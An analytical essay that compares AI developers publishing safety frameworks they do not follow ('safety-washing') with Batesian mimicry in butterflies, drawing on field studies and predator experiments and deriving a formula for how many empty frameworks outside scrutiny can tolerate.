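# Safety-washing as Batesian mimicry: do AI developers that practise safety limit how many others only imitate them?

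## What the comparison claims

Safety-washing means presenting an AI company, or its work, as safer than its practice warrants. In biology, Batesian mimicry occurs when a harmless species copies the warning signal of a harmful one, and predators avoid both. In each case, one party uses resources to maintain a real quality and displays it, while another copies the display without doing so. Biologists have found that such mimicry tends to limit itself, because predators heed a warning signal less when too many of the animals carrying it are harmless. If the same holds for AI developers, those that practise safety would limit how many others can imitate them without practising it.

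### Batesian mimicry

Batesian mimicry is named after Henry Walter Bates, an English naturalist who collected butterflies in the Amazon and published his account of the pattern in 1862. A good modern example involves two butterflies on the Ryukyu Islands of southern Japan. The swallowtail *Papilio polytes* is edible, while *Pachliopta aristolochiae* tastes bad to birds. A bird that has tried the bad-tasting species avoids anything that looks like it, including some *P. polytes* females. The bad-tasting species is the original (biologists call it the "model", but that word has another meaning in AI), the look-alike females are the imitators, and the birds are the audience.

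The other *P. polytes* females look like the males, which have no warning pattern. The usual explanation for why a disguise that works has not spread to all females is negative frequency dependence, which means that a strategy works less well the more common it becomes. When most butterflies with the warning pattern are originals, most birds that try one get a bad meal and learn to stay away. As imitators multiply, more birds get a good meal, so they attack the pattern more often and the disguise gives less protection. Eventually a disguised female does no better than a plain one, and the share of disguised females stops growing. That share should be higher where originals are plentiful.

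Tsurui‐Sato, Sato and colleagues (2019) checked this on five of the islands in *Evidence for frequency‐dependent selection maintaining polymorphism in the Batesian mimic Papilio polytes*. They netted and counted butterflies between 2014 and 2017 and found that disguised females made up a larger share of *P. polytes* females where the original was relatively more abundant. Islands with closely related populations might simply have inherited a similar mix of females, so they also compared the butterflies' mitochondrial DNA and found that relatedness did not explain the pattern. Five islands is a small sample, but the share of disguised females also rose rapidly on Miyako Island between 1975 and 1989, once the original had established itself there.

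Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026), in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, distinguish deceptive mimicry from cases where rarity is an advantage in itself. Under deceptive mimicry, an imitator's advantage depends on the ratio of imitators to originals. Tsurui‐Sato and colleagues therefore measure the advantage of the disguise as the number of originals divided by the number of originals plus disguised females. They leave out the plain females because a butterfly without the warning pattern doesn't affect how birds respond to it.

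In Müllerian mimicry, all the species that share a signal are defended, so a predator is right to avoid any of them. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* (Casey, Massey and Mishra, 2020) distinguishes Müllerian signals, which are honest and benefit both sender and receiver, from Batesian signals, which deceive receivers whose interests conflict with the sender's.

### Safety-washing

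The word *safety-washing* is modelled on *greenwashing*, in which companies misleadingly present themselves or their products as better for the environment than they are. Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong, begins with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Chevron reportedly spends little on the land and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist, but warns that the story comes from a book critical of Chevron. Scholl expected something similar in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. As the field drew more money and attention, more people would have a reason to present their projects as more helpful to alignment than they were. The term may be older, since one reader replied that people in AI ethics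 were already using it in 2018.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023 applied the term to whole companies. It said that a company safety-washes when it misleads people into thinking that its products are safe or that safety is a high priority for it. For example, the company might set up a safety team and feature it in the press but give it little power. The post also said that a company has less reason to work on safety if it can win approval just by appearing safe, which bears on the mimicry argument.

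Greenwashing does not have to involve a lie, or even do harm. Scholl's other example is the hotel sign that asks guests to reuse their towels, which probably helps the environment slightly and which some hoteliers put up because they care. The parallel with AI is also loose, because an outsider can measure a factory's emissions, but experts do not agree on what a developer should do to make AI safe. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a developer is less safe than it claims. The narrower question of whether it follows its own published rules does have an answer.

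Researchers also use "safety-washing" in a more technical sense. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared models' scores on safety benchmarks, standard tests meant to measure safety, with their scores on tests of general ability. Many of the safety scores rose with general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, the correlation with general capability was 78.7%. A developer could therefore train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. This problem comes from a flaw in the benchmarks, and it can arise even when a developer keeps every promise it has made, whereas the mimicry argument concerns whether developers keep their promises.

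### What a safety framework is

Developers make those promises in safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines these as corporate policies that outline how a company manages risk and justify why its practices keep the risk acceptable. Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments, in which the company promises to take a stated precaution if tests show that a model has some dangerous ability. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for cyberattack if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

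METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. METR, a research group that tests AI models, had proposed such policies in 2023. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards on released models and some arrangement for accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development, which is the more demanding promise. METR also quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which obliges large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A company can write and publish a framework without implementing or complying with it, and the framework is empty if it does not govern what the company does.

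Anyone can read the thresholds in a developer's safety policy and compare one version with the next. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, noticed that Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had dropped a cyberattack category for which the earlier version 2.2 had never settled a threshold. Developers also commonly publish test results when they release a model, but the tests are often internal and proprietary. Anterola and colleagues point out that this makes it hard for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Even careful readers cannot always tell who answers for a failure. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analysed 75 safety documents from three companies and found that they spread responsibility across companies, users and governments while leaving accountability unclear.

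Outsiders mostly cannot see whether a threshold ever changed a decision, though there are some signs that thresholds do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out a crossed threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution. These announcements are evidence, but they are the developers' own accounts, and the companies might have added the safeguards anyway. The report describes outside assessment of compliance as limited so far, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists. Invited reviewers see more. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.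 That review examined actual practice, but it covered only some of the systems at one company.

### Who plays which part

No published work appears to apply the Batesian model to AI developers. The comparison below is therefore an inference from biology and from work on other kinds of imposture.

| Role | Butterflies on the Ryukyu Islands | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | *Pachliopta aristolochiae*, which tastes bad | A developer that practises what its framework says |
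| Imitator | Disguised *P. polytes* females | A developer with an empty framework |
| Neither | Plain *P. polytes* females | A developer that publishes no framework |
| Signal | The warning pattern | The published framework |
| Audience | Birds | Customers, investors, staff, regulators, the public |
| Challenge | Attacking the butterfly | Investigating, suing, regulating, withholding business |

The third row covers silent developers, those that have not published a framework. By METR's count, twenty companies had pledged to publish one by December 2025 and twelve had done so. A silent developer is not safety-washing in the sense used here, whatever its practice is like, because it displays no signal for anyone to doubt. The washing share, *q*, is therefore the fraction of developers with a published framework whose framework is empty. It leaves out silent developers for the same reason that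 the butterfly count leaves out plain females. Staying silent is becoming less of an option, however, at least for the large developers that California's law covers.

Two developers that both do what they say may publish near-identical safety frameworks, which would be Müllerian rather than Batesian mimicry. Similarity between frameworks is therefore not enough to show that one developer is only imitating the other. Telling the two cases apart requires checking whether each developer does what its framework says.

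The comparison fits the audience less well. A Batesian mimic wants its audience to stay away, while an AI developer plausibly wants to attract some readers and deter others. A safety framework serves to attract customers, investors and recruits. This use is closer to aggressive mimicry, in which a predator poses as harmless to get close to its prey. *Why Do Firms Choose to Greenwash* (Ille and Sanchez Carrera, 2025), whose model is the nearest economic precedent, classifies greenwashing this way. A framework can work more like a warning pattern for regulators, by giving them a reason to hold off. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines this second use, treating the safety and privacy measures that companies adopt as means of influencing the law. The argument about numbers can still hold, because both uses depend on an audience that trusts the signal, and copies can erode that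 trust in either case.

A harder mismatch is that regulators may not be deterred from investigating developers with sound safety frameworks. Such an investigation wastes some effort and perhaps some goodwill, whereas a bird that attacks a poisonous butterfly is poisoned.

### Two versions of the conjecture

Human impostors can face the same feedback as butterflies. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (Fearon, 2013) models cases such as a minor who buys alcohol with a fake driving licence. Checking is hardly worth the seller's effort when few people try to pass, but it becomes worthwhile when many do, which makes trying riskier. If the checker ends up checking only some people, the share of impostors settles at a level that depends on how much effort checking takes, how accurate it is, and how much harm a missed impostor does. That level does not depend on how badly the impostors want to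 pass.

Carried over to AI, that level is the ceiling, written *q\**: the washing share above which it becomes worthwhile for the audience to challenge.

The weak version of the conjecture holds that such a ceiling exists, and that the number of imitators it allows rises and falls with the number of originals. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders begin to challenge published frameworks once more than a quarter of them are empty. Nine developers that practise safety then leave room for three that do not. If six of the nine stop publishing, the remaining three leave room for only one.

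The strong version holds that imitators must stay a minority, so the ceiling on their share must be below one half. This does not follow from the weak version. If the ceiling were four fifths, three originals would allow up to twelve imitators. The number of originals would still limit the number of imitators, but most published frameworks could be empty.

Some field evidence from biology favours the strong version. *Does spatial variation in predation pressure modulate selection for aposematism?*, a study of butterflies with warning colours, reports 1,405 originals and 61 imitators across three groups of look-alike species. *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect batesian mimicry* describes an experiment with artificial butterflies. Predators spared both the original and the imitator in Ecuador, where the original is much more common, but attacked the imitator more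 readily in Costa Rica, where the two are about equally common. The imitator was therefore already too common in Costa Rica to be as well protected, though it is an imperfect copy, and a closer one might stay protected at a higher proportion.

Other models support the comparison less. In the simulation behind *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, protection depended on the absolute number of originals, not their ratio to imitators, so extra imitators often did no harm. Originals still matter there, as the weak version requires, but there is no fixed share at which the disguise fails. The greenwashing model of Ille and Sanchez Carrera is a bigger problem for both versions. In it, public suspicion grows with the share of greenwashers among the firms that look green, which is the same fraction as *q*. Yet if the disguise is effective enough, the market settles into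 a state where every firm greenwashes and no genuine firm is left to imitate.

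## The case that honest developers limit imitators

The argument for a limit on imitators depends on comparing the risk outsiders take by trusting a safety framework with the risk they take by challenging it. Biologists made the same comparison for birds and butterflies long before they expressed it mathematically.

### From Bates to Fisher

Bates linked mimicry to rarity in the paper that introduced the idea, *Contributions to an insect fauna of the Amazon Valley*. According to *Evolution of Diversity in Warning Color and Mimicry* (Mallet and Joron, 1999), he found that unrelated butterflies shared one colour pattern in one place and a different one a few hundred miles away. He argued that edible species were copying abundant, slow-flying ones that tasted bad. He also thought that any rare species, edible or not, should benefit from resembling a common one. When two similar species were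 both common, he attributed their resemblance to local conditions.

Charles Darwin also reported, in the 1866 edition of *On the Origin of Species*, that imitators were "almost invariably rare insects" while the species they copied were abundant. Alfred Russel Wallace's *Darwinism* gives Bates's estimate that in some cases there was less than one imitator per thousand originals. These counts do not prove that imitators have to be rare. Gilbert (2005), in *The Evolution of Imperfect Mimicry*, reports Turner's 1984 suggestion that abundant originals attract more imitators, so imitators may look scarce only because they tend to copy very common species.

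The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher gave a reason why the number of imitators should matter in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). Birds either inherit or learn the habit of rejecting prey with a particular pattern. An inherited habit could not last if the good meals the birds missed outweighed the bad meals they avoided, and a learned habit would disappear sooner. For the habit to last, imitators must therefore be rare enough, or originals nasty enough, that birds benefit from rejecting both. Otherwise the situation is temporary, and the birds have yet to adapt.

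Fisher did not conclude that imitators must be rarer than the species they copy. If that species is extremely nasty, or the imitator is a poor meal, extra imitators barely weaken a bird's motive to avoid both. The weak and strong versions of the conjecture were therefore already distinct in 1930.

### Deriving the ceiling

Fisher's reasoning becomes an equation once each outcome has a value. Suppose that an outsider picks a published framework and cannot tell from the document whether the developer follows it. The chance that it is empty is then *q*, the washing share. Three more quantities, in the same units, describe what a challenge brings:

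- *b* is the gain from challenging an empty framework. A regulator might force the developer to improve, for example, or a customer might avoid an unsafe product.
- *c* is the loss from challenging a real framework, such as a delayed contract or a soured relationship.
- *k* is the checking cost, which the outsider pays in both cases.

Leaving a framework alone counts as zero, so any harm that a challenge would have prevented goes into *b*. An outsider who challenges gains *b* with probability *q*, loses *c* with probability 1 − *q*, and always pays *k*. The average result is

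*qb* − (1 − *q*)*c* − *k*.

Challenging pays when this is above zero, which means when *q*(*b* + *c*) is greater than *c* + *k*. The ceiling is therefore

*q\** = (*c* + *k*) / (*b* + *c*).

If *b* = 10 and *c* = 5, values chosen only for illustration, then *k* = 1 gives a ceiling of 6/15, or 40%. When only 20% of frameworks are empty, a challenge brings 2 − 4 − 1 = −3 on average, and outsiders do better to trust. At 60%, it brings 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. Raising *k* to 4 moves the ceiling to 60%. At *k* = 10 the ceiling reaches 100% and no longer limits empty frameworks, because even if every framework were empty, the gain from exposing one would only equal *k*. Fisher's condition is the case where *k* = 0, since a bird that bites a butterfly needs no separate investigation. The ceiling is then *c*/(*b* + *c*), or one third.

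The ceiling rises when a mistake does the audience more harm, because the audience becomes more cautious. *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics* (Pike and Burman, 2023) found that people playing the predator let cruder imitators pass when a mistake brought an electric shock rather than a vibration. Regulators may lose little by investigating a sound developer, which would lower the ceiling. If that loss, *c*, is zero, the ceiling is *k*/*b*, or 10% with *b* = 10 and *k* = 1.

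If AI systems become able to do more harm, exposing an empty framework should become more valuable. Raising *b* from 10 to 40, with *c* = 5 and *k* = 4, lowers the ceiling from 60% to 20%. Safety-washing would then become harder to sustain as it became more dangerous. But *c* and *k* might also rise, because wrongly holding up a sound developer does more harm when its product is worth more, and a more complex system may take longer to check. If all three rise in proportion, the ceiling does not change.

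AI developers also face several audiences, each with its own *b*, *c* and *k*. An investor may have a ceiling of 60% and a regulator a ceiling of 20%. The lower ceiling takes effect first, provided that the regulator's challenge takes away what the imitator gained. The limit can therefore hold even if some audiences are not vigilant.

### From a share to a count

The ceiling also fixes how many imitators a given number of originals can shelter. Suppose that *N* developers practise what they publish and *M* do not. At the ceiling, *M*/*N* equals *q\**/(1 − *q\**). Since 1 − *q\** is (*b* − *k*)/(*b* + *c*), the sum *b* + *c* cancels, which leaves

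*M* = *N* × (*c* + *k*) / (*b* − *k*).

The table works this out with *b* = 10 and *c* = 5.

| Checking cost *k* | Ceiling *q\** | Imitators allowed by 12 originals | Imitators allowed by 6 originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 40% | 8 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 60% | 18 | 9 |
| 7 | 80% | 48 | 24 |
| 10 | 100% | No limit | No limit |

Halving the number of originals halves the number of imitators wherever a limit exists. Suppose that *k* is 1 and that 12 originals protect 8 imitators. If 6 originals withdraw their frameworks, 8 of the remaining 14 frameworks (57%) are empty. A challenge now yields about 2.6 on average, so outsiders have reason to keep challenging until only 4 imitators are left.

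The number of imitators also rises much faster than their share. Raising the checking cost from 4 to 7 lifts the ceiling on their share from 60% to 80%, but it increases the number of imitators that 12 originals can protect from 18 to 48.

The weak version of the conjecture follows from this derivation if the cost of checking is less than the value of exposing an empty framework. The strong version does not, because *q\** is below one half only when *c* + 2*k* is less than *b*. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 5, the checking cost would have to be below 2.5. The logic of mimicry does not guarantee that, so the strong version requires evidence about what challenges cost and achieve. Many biologists nevertheless treated the rarity of imitators as part of the theory. Gilbert notes that descriptions of Batesian mimicry constantly repeated this claim, even though Holling had rejected it in 1965 based on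 simulations.

Some field evidence fits the weak version. Gilbert cites 1959 work by Sheppard that found a close correlation between the abundance of originals and imitators in butterflies. The equation also implies that imitators should not exist without originals, but *Eco-evolutionary metapopulation dynamics of Batesian mimicry* (2025) notes that several studies have reported imitators living where there are no originals. *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection* (Kikuchi and Pfennig, 2013) offers one possible explanation, which is that predators may migrate from places where the original does live and bring their caution with them. Outsiders might likewise trust an AI developer's framework because safety documents have proved reliable in some other industry, and that trust would not depend on how many AI developers deserve it.

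With so few developers, each one also has a large effect on the washing share. If four of the twelve frameworks that METR compared were empty, the share would be 33%, and if five were, it would be 42%. Under a ceiling of 40%, one company's conduct could decide whether outsiders should trust the whole group.

### Why the share settles at the ceiling

When the share of imitators is below the ceiling, outsiders take frameworks on trust, so an imitator gains a good reputation without practising safety. This gives other developers a reason to publish empty frameworks, and the share rises. When the share is above the ceiling, outsiders challenge frameworks and imitators lose the reputation they had gained. Some then stop imitating, and the share falls.

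This balance requires the benefit of imitation to shrink as imitators multiply. If an empty framework cost a fixed amount of money to write and its benefit never changed, publishing one would be worthwhile for every developer that didn't intend to follow it, or for none. Fisher described the same effect in a species whose members copy two different originals. If one disguise becomes more common, it protects less well and the other protects better, so the proportions move back towards where they were.

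Falk and colleagues expect similar principles to hold where the signal attracts its audience, as when some male bluegill sunfish pass as females. This gets them into other males' nests, where they fertilise eggs.

At the ceiling, outsiders gain nothing on average by challenging a framework, so they may challenge some and leave others alone. Suppose an imitator gains *v* if nobody challenges it and loses *f* if somebody does. If outsiders challenge a fraction *p* of frameworks, imitation breaks even when (1 − *p*)*v* = *pf*, so *p* = *v*/(*v* + *f*). With *v* = 3 and *f* = 9, outsiders challenge a quarter of the frameworks. If the prize for seeming safe triples to 9, they challenge half of them, but the ceiling stays the same because it does not depend on *v*. That is why Fearon's level of human impostors did not depend on how badly they wanted to pass. On this account, a rush of money into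 AI would bring more challenges rather than a larger share of empty frameworks.

Predators may well behave in this partial way. In Dill's *Calculated risk-taking by predators as a factor in Batesian mimicry* (1975), a simulated predator samples only some of the look-alike prey it meets. It takes fewer risks when originals are more common relative to imitators or when other food is easier to find.

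Two things could upset the balance. If outsiders are slow to notice a change, the share of imitators can climb well past the ceiling before they react, then fall well below it, and continue to swing without settling. The more serious possibility is that a company caught with an empty framework keeps its customers and its licence to operate. Imitation can then be profitable even when outsiders challenge everyone, which could produce something like the market in Ille and Sanchez Carrera's model where every firm greenwashes.

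### What the originals lose

Once the share of imitators passes the ceiling, developers that practise safety suffer too, because outsiders who cannot tell the two kinds apart challenge both. When imitators are a minority, most of the challenges they provoke fall on honest developers. If the ceiling is 40%, for example, honest developers receive three in five challenges when the share reaches it.

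Imitators harm the butterflies they copy in a similar way. Gilbert explains that some predators meet an imitator first, learn that the pattern is good to eat and then attack originals by mistake. Predators can do less harm by tasting prey before they swallow it. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* describes how birds may sample prey in this way when a warning pattern becomes unreliable. In AI, a brief inspection that a sound developer passes easily would likewise reduce the harm that each mistaken challenge does to the developer.

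How much imitators harm the originals also depends on what else the audience could be doing. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* argues that predators with plenty of other prey don't need to find out which warning-coloured animals are edible. A regulator with many other cases might similarly leave every AI developer alone. But a customer who goes elsewhere takes business away from honest developers as well as imitators.

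Fisher expected originals to evolve to look different from their imitators, but this is difficult. Kikuchi and Pfennig explain that the first few originals with a new pattern get little protection from it, because predators have not learned what it means. Imitators are also under stronger pressure to keep up, and Gilbert concludes that they always match the original eventually. An honest developer, unlike a butterfly, can choose a signal that is harder to fake, for instance by inviting in outside reviewers. It would still have to persuade its audience that the new signal means something.

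### When some frameworks look more suspect

The derivation treats all frameworks as identical from the outside, but real imitators are often imperfect copies. *Batesian mimicry and signal detection theory* (Smyth, Pearce and Oaten, 1975) connected this problem to a theory that psychologists developed to study decisions made on unclear evidence, and biologists have used it since. In models based on this theory, the predator sees how closely an animal resembles the original and attacks if the resemblance is poor enough. A bird that attacks more readily catches more imitators but also bites more originals, and it cannot reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

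Kikuchi and Pfennig list four things that determine where a predator should set its threshold for attacking: what it loses by attacking an original (*c*), what it gains by attacking an imitator (*b*), the relative numbers of the two (which give *q*), and what other prey there is. The ceiling therefore still applies, but to the chance that one particular framework is empty rather than to the average across all frameworks.

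Suppose that the ceiling is 40%, that 20% of frameworks are empty, and that vague thresholds are three times as common in empty frameworks as in real ones. Among frameworks with vague thresholds, the ratio of empty to real is then 0.2 × 3 to 0.8, so about 43% are empty. This is above the ceiling, so outsiders would have reason to challenge those frameworks even though the overall share of empty frameworks is only half the ceiling. Careful reading can therefore catch some imitators well before they become common.

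The advantage may not last. Fisher observed that as predators become more discerning, imitators come to resemble originals more closely, and an imitating developer can quickly replace a vague threshold with a precise one. But in *The evolution of imperfect mimicry*, Sherratt (2002) found that beyond a certain level of likeness, there is little or no selection for a closer one if the imitator is relatively rare, if it makes a poor meal or if the original is costly to attack. Crude, empty safety frameworks are therefore most likely to survive where most developers are honest.

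### What the derivation assumes

The derivation treats the number of originals as fixed and lets only the number of imitators change. That is reasonable for butterflies that are always distasteful, but a developer can stop practising what it publishes. The derivation also holds the audience constant, although the number of journalists, auditors and officials who watch AI developers can change. *The effect of predator population dynamics on Batesian mimicry complexes* (2022) found that changes in predator numbers, together with other available prey, can keep warning signals scarce even when experiments suggest that they are highly advantageous.

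The argument also assumes that outsiders cannot tell frameworks apart, at least with the checking they are willing to do before deciding whether to challenge. This assumption matters least, because an outsider who can tell them apart can apply the same ceiling to each framework separately.

A harder requirement is that the audience knows *q*. Fisher's birds could inherit a suitable level of caution or learn it over many meals, but outsiders have had neither long experience of AI developers nor many to learn from. While the share of empty frameworks is below the ceiling, outsiders who trust every framework never find out how many are empty, so the share can pass the ceiling unnoticed. Some people must keep checking even when it is not worthwhile for them, or the information has to come from elsewhere, such as staff who speak out or accidents that reveal a broken promise. Fisher adds that the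 relevant frequencies are those among the prey that predators meet, which may differ from those a collector finds. Similarly, for a customer who deals with only three developers, the share among those three matters more than the share across the industry.

Finally, the derivation assumes that whoever challenges also bears the results. A bird suffers from its own mistakes and eats what it catches, so *b*, *c* and *k* all apply to the same animal. A journalist who spends months exposing an empty framework bears the whole checking cost, *k*, while most of the benefit goes to the public. When the journalist decides whether to challenge, *b* is only their own share of that benefit. If that share is smaller than *k*, the journalist's decision sets no ceiling on imitators, however much the public would gain.

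## The case that imitators can outnumber originals

Mathematically, the ceiling on imitators' share can be above one half. Whether imitators stay a minority depends on what audiences gain and lose, and several well-known experiments and field counts in biology have found imitators doing well even when they outnumbered the originals.

### Starlings, great tits and mealworms

In the classic experiment, published in 1960, the zoologist Jane Brower painted mealworms to look alike and made some of them bitter with quinine. The bitter mealworms were the originals, and the painted ones without quinine were perfect imitators. She offered them to captive starlings in different proportions. When 10%, 30% or 60% of the painted mealworms were imitators, the birds rejected about 80% of the imitators. When 90% were imitators, two birds still rejected 17% of the imitators.

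At 60%, imitators outnumbered originals by three to two, yet they were about as safe as they had been at 10%. The ceiling formula roughly explains why. The checking cost is zero for a bird, so only the loss from biting an original and the gain from eating an imitator matter. A ceiling above 60% means that the bird lost more than one and a half times as much from biting a bitter mealworm as it gained from eating a good one. The sharp drop in protection at 90% suggests that the loss was less than nine times the gain. The ceiling is above one half throughout this wide range.

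Edmunds (2008), in *Hoverflies*, cites this experiment as evidence that imitators of a nasty enough original gain some protection even when they outnumber it by nine to one. The protection at that ratio is slight, since the birds rejected only 17% of the imitators. The result at 60% is a more serious problem for the strong version of the conjecture.

Mappes, Alatalo and Lindström (1997) tested imperfect imitators in *Imperfect Batesian mimicry*, whereas Brower's were perfect copies. They gave great tits one prey item at a time in random order, and varied both the proportion of originals and how bad the originals tasted. Imitators gained most when originals outnumbered them, and both kinds survived better when there were fewer imitators. This supports negative frequency dependence but does not show that protection ends once imitators become a majority.

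How bad the original tasted also affected how carefully the birds looked. According to Gilbert, when the original was highly distasteful, the birds did not tell the two apart, whatever the proportions, and poor copies did well. When the original was only slightly distasteful, the birds told the two apart if originals were common but not if they were rare. Imitators then gained some protection, though less than they got from a highly distasteful original.

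The tits could therefore distinguish the two kinds but did not always use that ability. Similarly, a customer that depends on one AI developer for an essential service might notice that the developer's safety framework is suspiciously vague but say nothing, because it could lose the service if it made a mistaken accusation. A regulator that loses little by asking questions is more like a tit facing a slightly bitter mealworm, and might challenge the same framework.

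### A simulation in which the share hardly matters

A more radical challenge comes from the simulation in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, published in 2008 by the biologists Atsushi Honma, Koh-ichi Takakura and Takayoshi Nishida. It gave the predator food other than originals and imitators, which earlier simulations had mostly left out.

Each kind of prey has a value between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 is unpalatable. The original is worth 0.2 and a highly edible imitator 0.8, but they look identical, so the predator keeps a single estimate for both. After each bite, it moves its estimate towards the value of what it has just eaten. It moves halfway in the runs comparing different densities of prey, where the learning rate was 0.5. The predator also forgets, so its estimate drifts back up towards 1 over time. It attacks only if its estimate is at least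 *T*, a threshold that represents how well it can do on other food.

Time passes in short intervals, and the predator meets at most one of these animals in each. If the density of originals is 0.2, the predator meets an original in about 20% of intervals. The three biologists simulated 5,000 predators for 1,000 intervals under each set of conditions and recorded the proportion of encounters with originals in which the predator attacked.

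When other food was as good as the imitators and easy to find (*T* of 0.8 or more), adding imitators did not increase the risk to originals. The test used an original density of 0.2 and an imitator density of 0.7, so 78% of the animals with the warning pattern were imitators.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let *T* be 0.8, and suppose that forgetting closes 2% of the gap between the estimate and 1 in each interval. A predator starts attacking again when its estimate climbs back to 0.8. Eating an imitator worth 0.8 does not lower the estimate below 0.8, so the predator keeps attacking. Biting an original cuts the estimate to about 0.5, and the predator then ignores both kinds for the 45 or so intervals the estimate takes to recover. With originals at a density of 0.2, the predator takes five intervals on average to find one. It therefore attacks during about 5 intervals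 in every 50, and an animal with the warning pattern has about a 10% chance of being attacked at each meeting.

In this calculation, the risk to each imitator does not depend on the number of imitators. If that number doubles, the predator eats about twice as many. Halving the density of originals raises the risk to almost a fifth, because the predator then takes ten intervals to find an original.

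The full simulation supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Varying the density of originals while keeping the ratio at one to one changed the risk more than varying the ratio while keeping the density of originals constant. The overall pattern held when the biologists changed the speed of learning, switched off forgetting or tried more gradual rules for attacking. But it changed when less other food was available. A highly edible imitator then put originals at greater risk, as the traditional theory predicts.

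This result is compatible with the ceiling formula. In the simulation, a bird surrounded by food worth 0.8 gains nothing by catching an imitator worth 0.8, so *b* is zero and the formula sets no limit below 100%. Such cases may be common in nature.

In those cases, both versions of the conjecture fail. Encounters with originals keep the audience wary, but the number of originals does not limit the number of imitators. If twelve honest developers are enough to make outsiders cautious about challenging anyone, that caution could protect sixty imitators as well as six.

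### Why the same share can have different effects

The simulation may also explain why many experiments have found that the share of imitators matters. Experimenters often keep the total number of prey constant, so each imitator they add replaces an original. When the three biologists did the same in their simulation, the risk rose with the share of imitators, even with plenty of other food. They attribute this to the loss of originals. They also cite an experiment with birds in which the number of originals stayed constant, other food was sufficient, and edible imitators did not make attacks on originals or imitators more likely.

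For AI developers, it therefore matters how a given washing share came about. Suppose that twelve developers follow their frameworks and 24 newcomers publish empty ones. The washing share is then 67%, the same as if no newcomers arrived and eight of the original twelve stopped following their frameworks. But the first case has twelve originals and the second has only four. If the simulation is a good guide, imitators would be much safer in the first case.

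Extra imitators could even make one another safer. The biologists point out that predators' hunting does not usually rise in exact proportion to the number of prey. Outsiders who watch AI developers also have limited time. In the earlier example, where an imitator gained 3 if nobody challenged it and lost 9 if somebody did, imitators stopped gaining on average once outsiders challenged a quarter of all frameworks. If outsiders can manage only three challenges a year, they reach that quarter when there are 12 frameworks, but with 24 they challenge only an eighth, and an imitator gains 1.5 on average. Above a certain number of frameworks, each new empty one would make the others less likely to face a challenge, which is the opposite of negative frequency dependence. More money for regulators or auditors would raise that number.

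The argument is weaker where the audience has no good substitute. In *Alternative prey can change model–mimic dynamics between parasitism and mutualism*, Kokko, Mappes and Lindström asked whether a predator does better over its lifetime by eating everything or by avoiding every animal with the warning pattern. Their predator can be starving, well fed or poisoned, and it does best by spending as much time as possible well fed before it dies. When food is plentiful, it should avoid the pattern even if the imitators are quite edible. When food is scarce, it does better to try animals with the pattern. In one case, avoidance is the better policy until imitators become common and edible enough, and then eating everything becomes better, which again limits how common imitators can be.

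Birds behaved much as this predicts in an experiment reported in *The effect of alternative prey on the dynamics of imperfect Batesian and Müllerian mimicries*. Lindström, Alatalo and colleagues (2004) found that imperfect imitators disappeared from the prey population when other food was scarce. When other food was abundant, the birds put much less pressure on the imitators.

A journalist who could expose a bank or a drug company instead of an AI developer is like a bird with plenty of other food. An insurer that has already agreed to cover an AI developer's losses has no such alternative, because investigating another company would not reduce its risk from that developer. The share of safety frameworks that are empty should therefore matter more to the insurer than to the journalist.

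### Counting butterflies and hoverflies

Field counts of originals and imitators are harder to interpret than they look. *Does spatial variation in predation pressure modulate selection for aposematism?* counted 1,405 originals and 61 imitators at 11 sites in Sri Lanka and south-western China. Only 4% of the butterflies with these warning patterns were therefore imitators, which seems to favour the strong version. Beak marks on the butterflies' wings suggested that birds attacked imitators more often than originals.

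In the statistical analysis, however, the abundance of originals and imitators did not help explain the attack rates. The rates depended instead on how heavily birds attacked butterflies in general at each site. The survey therefore shows that imitators were rare, but not that they would have lost their protection if they had been common. Beak marks are also an indirect measure of attacks, because they are found only on butterflies that escaped.

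The experiment in *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect batesian mimicry* measured attacks more directly. The researchers put out 500 artificial butterflies of each kind in both Costa Rica and Ecuador. In Costa Rica, where they had recorded 36 live originals and 22 live imitators, birds attacked 56 of the artificial imitators and 30 of the artificial originals. In Ecuador, where they had recorded 84 live originals and one live imitator, birds attacked 9 artificial imitators and 10 artificial originals. The researchers concluded that the disguise can fail when only 38% of the butterflies are imitators, as in Costa Rica, and contrasted this with Brower's 60%.

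The 38% figure is unreliable because half of the 36 originals recorded in Costa Rica came from baited traps, which the imitator rarely enters. Sightings and netting alone give 18 originals and 22 imitators, so imitators make up 55%. From January to March 2016, around the start of the experiment, the researchers recorded twelve imitators and only one original. The birds may have been responding to a local majority of imitators. If so, the experiment still shows that the disguise can fail, but the ceiling on the share of imitators could be well above 38%.

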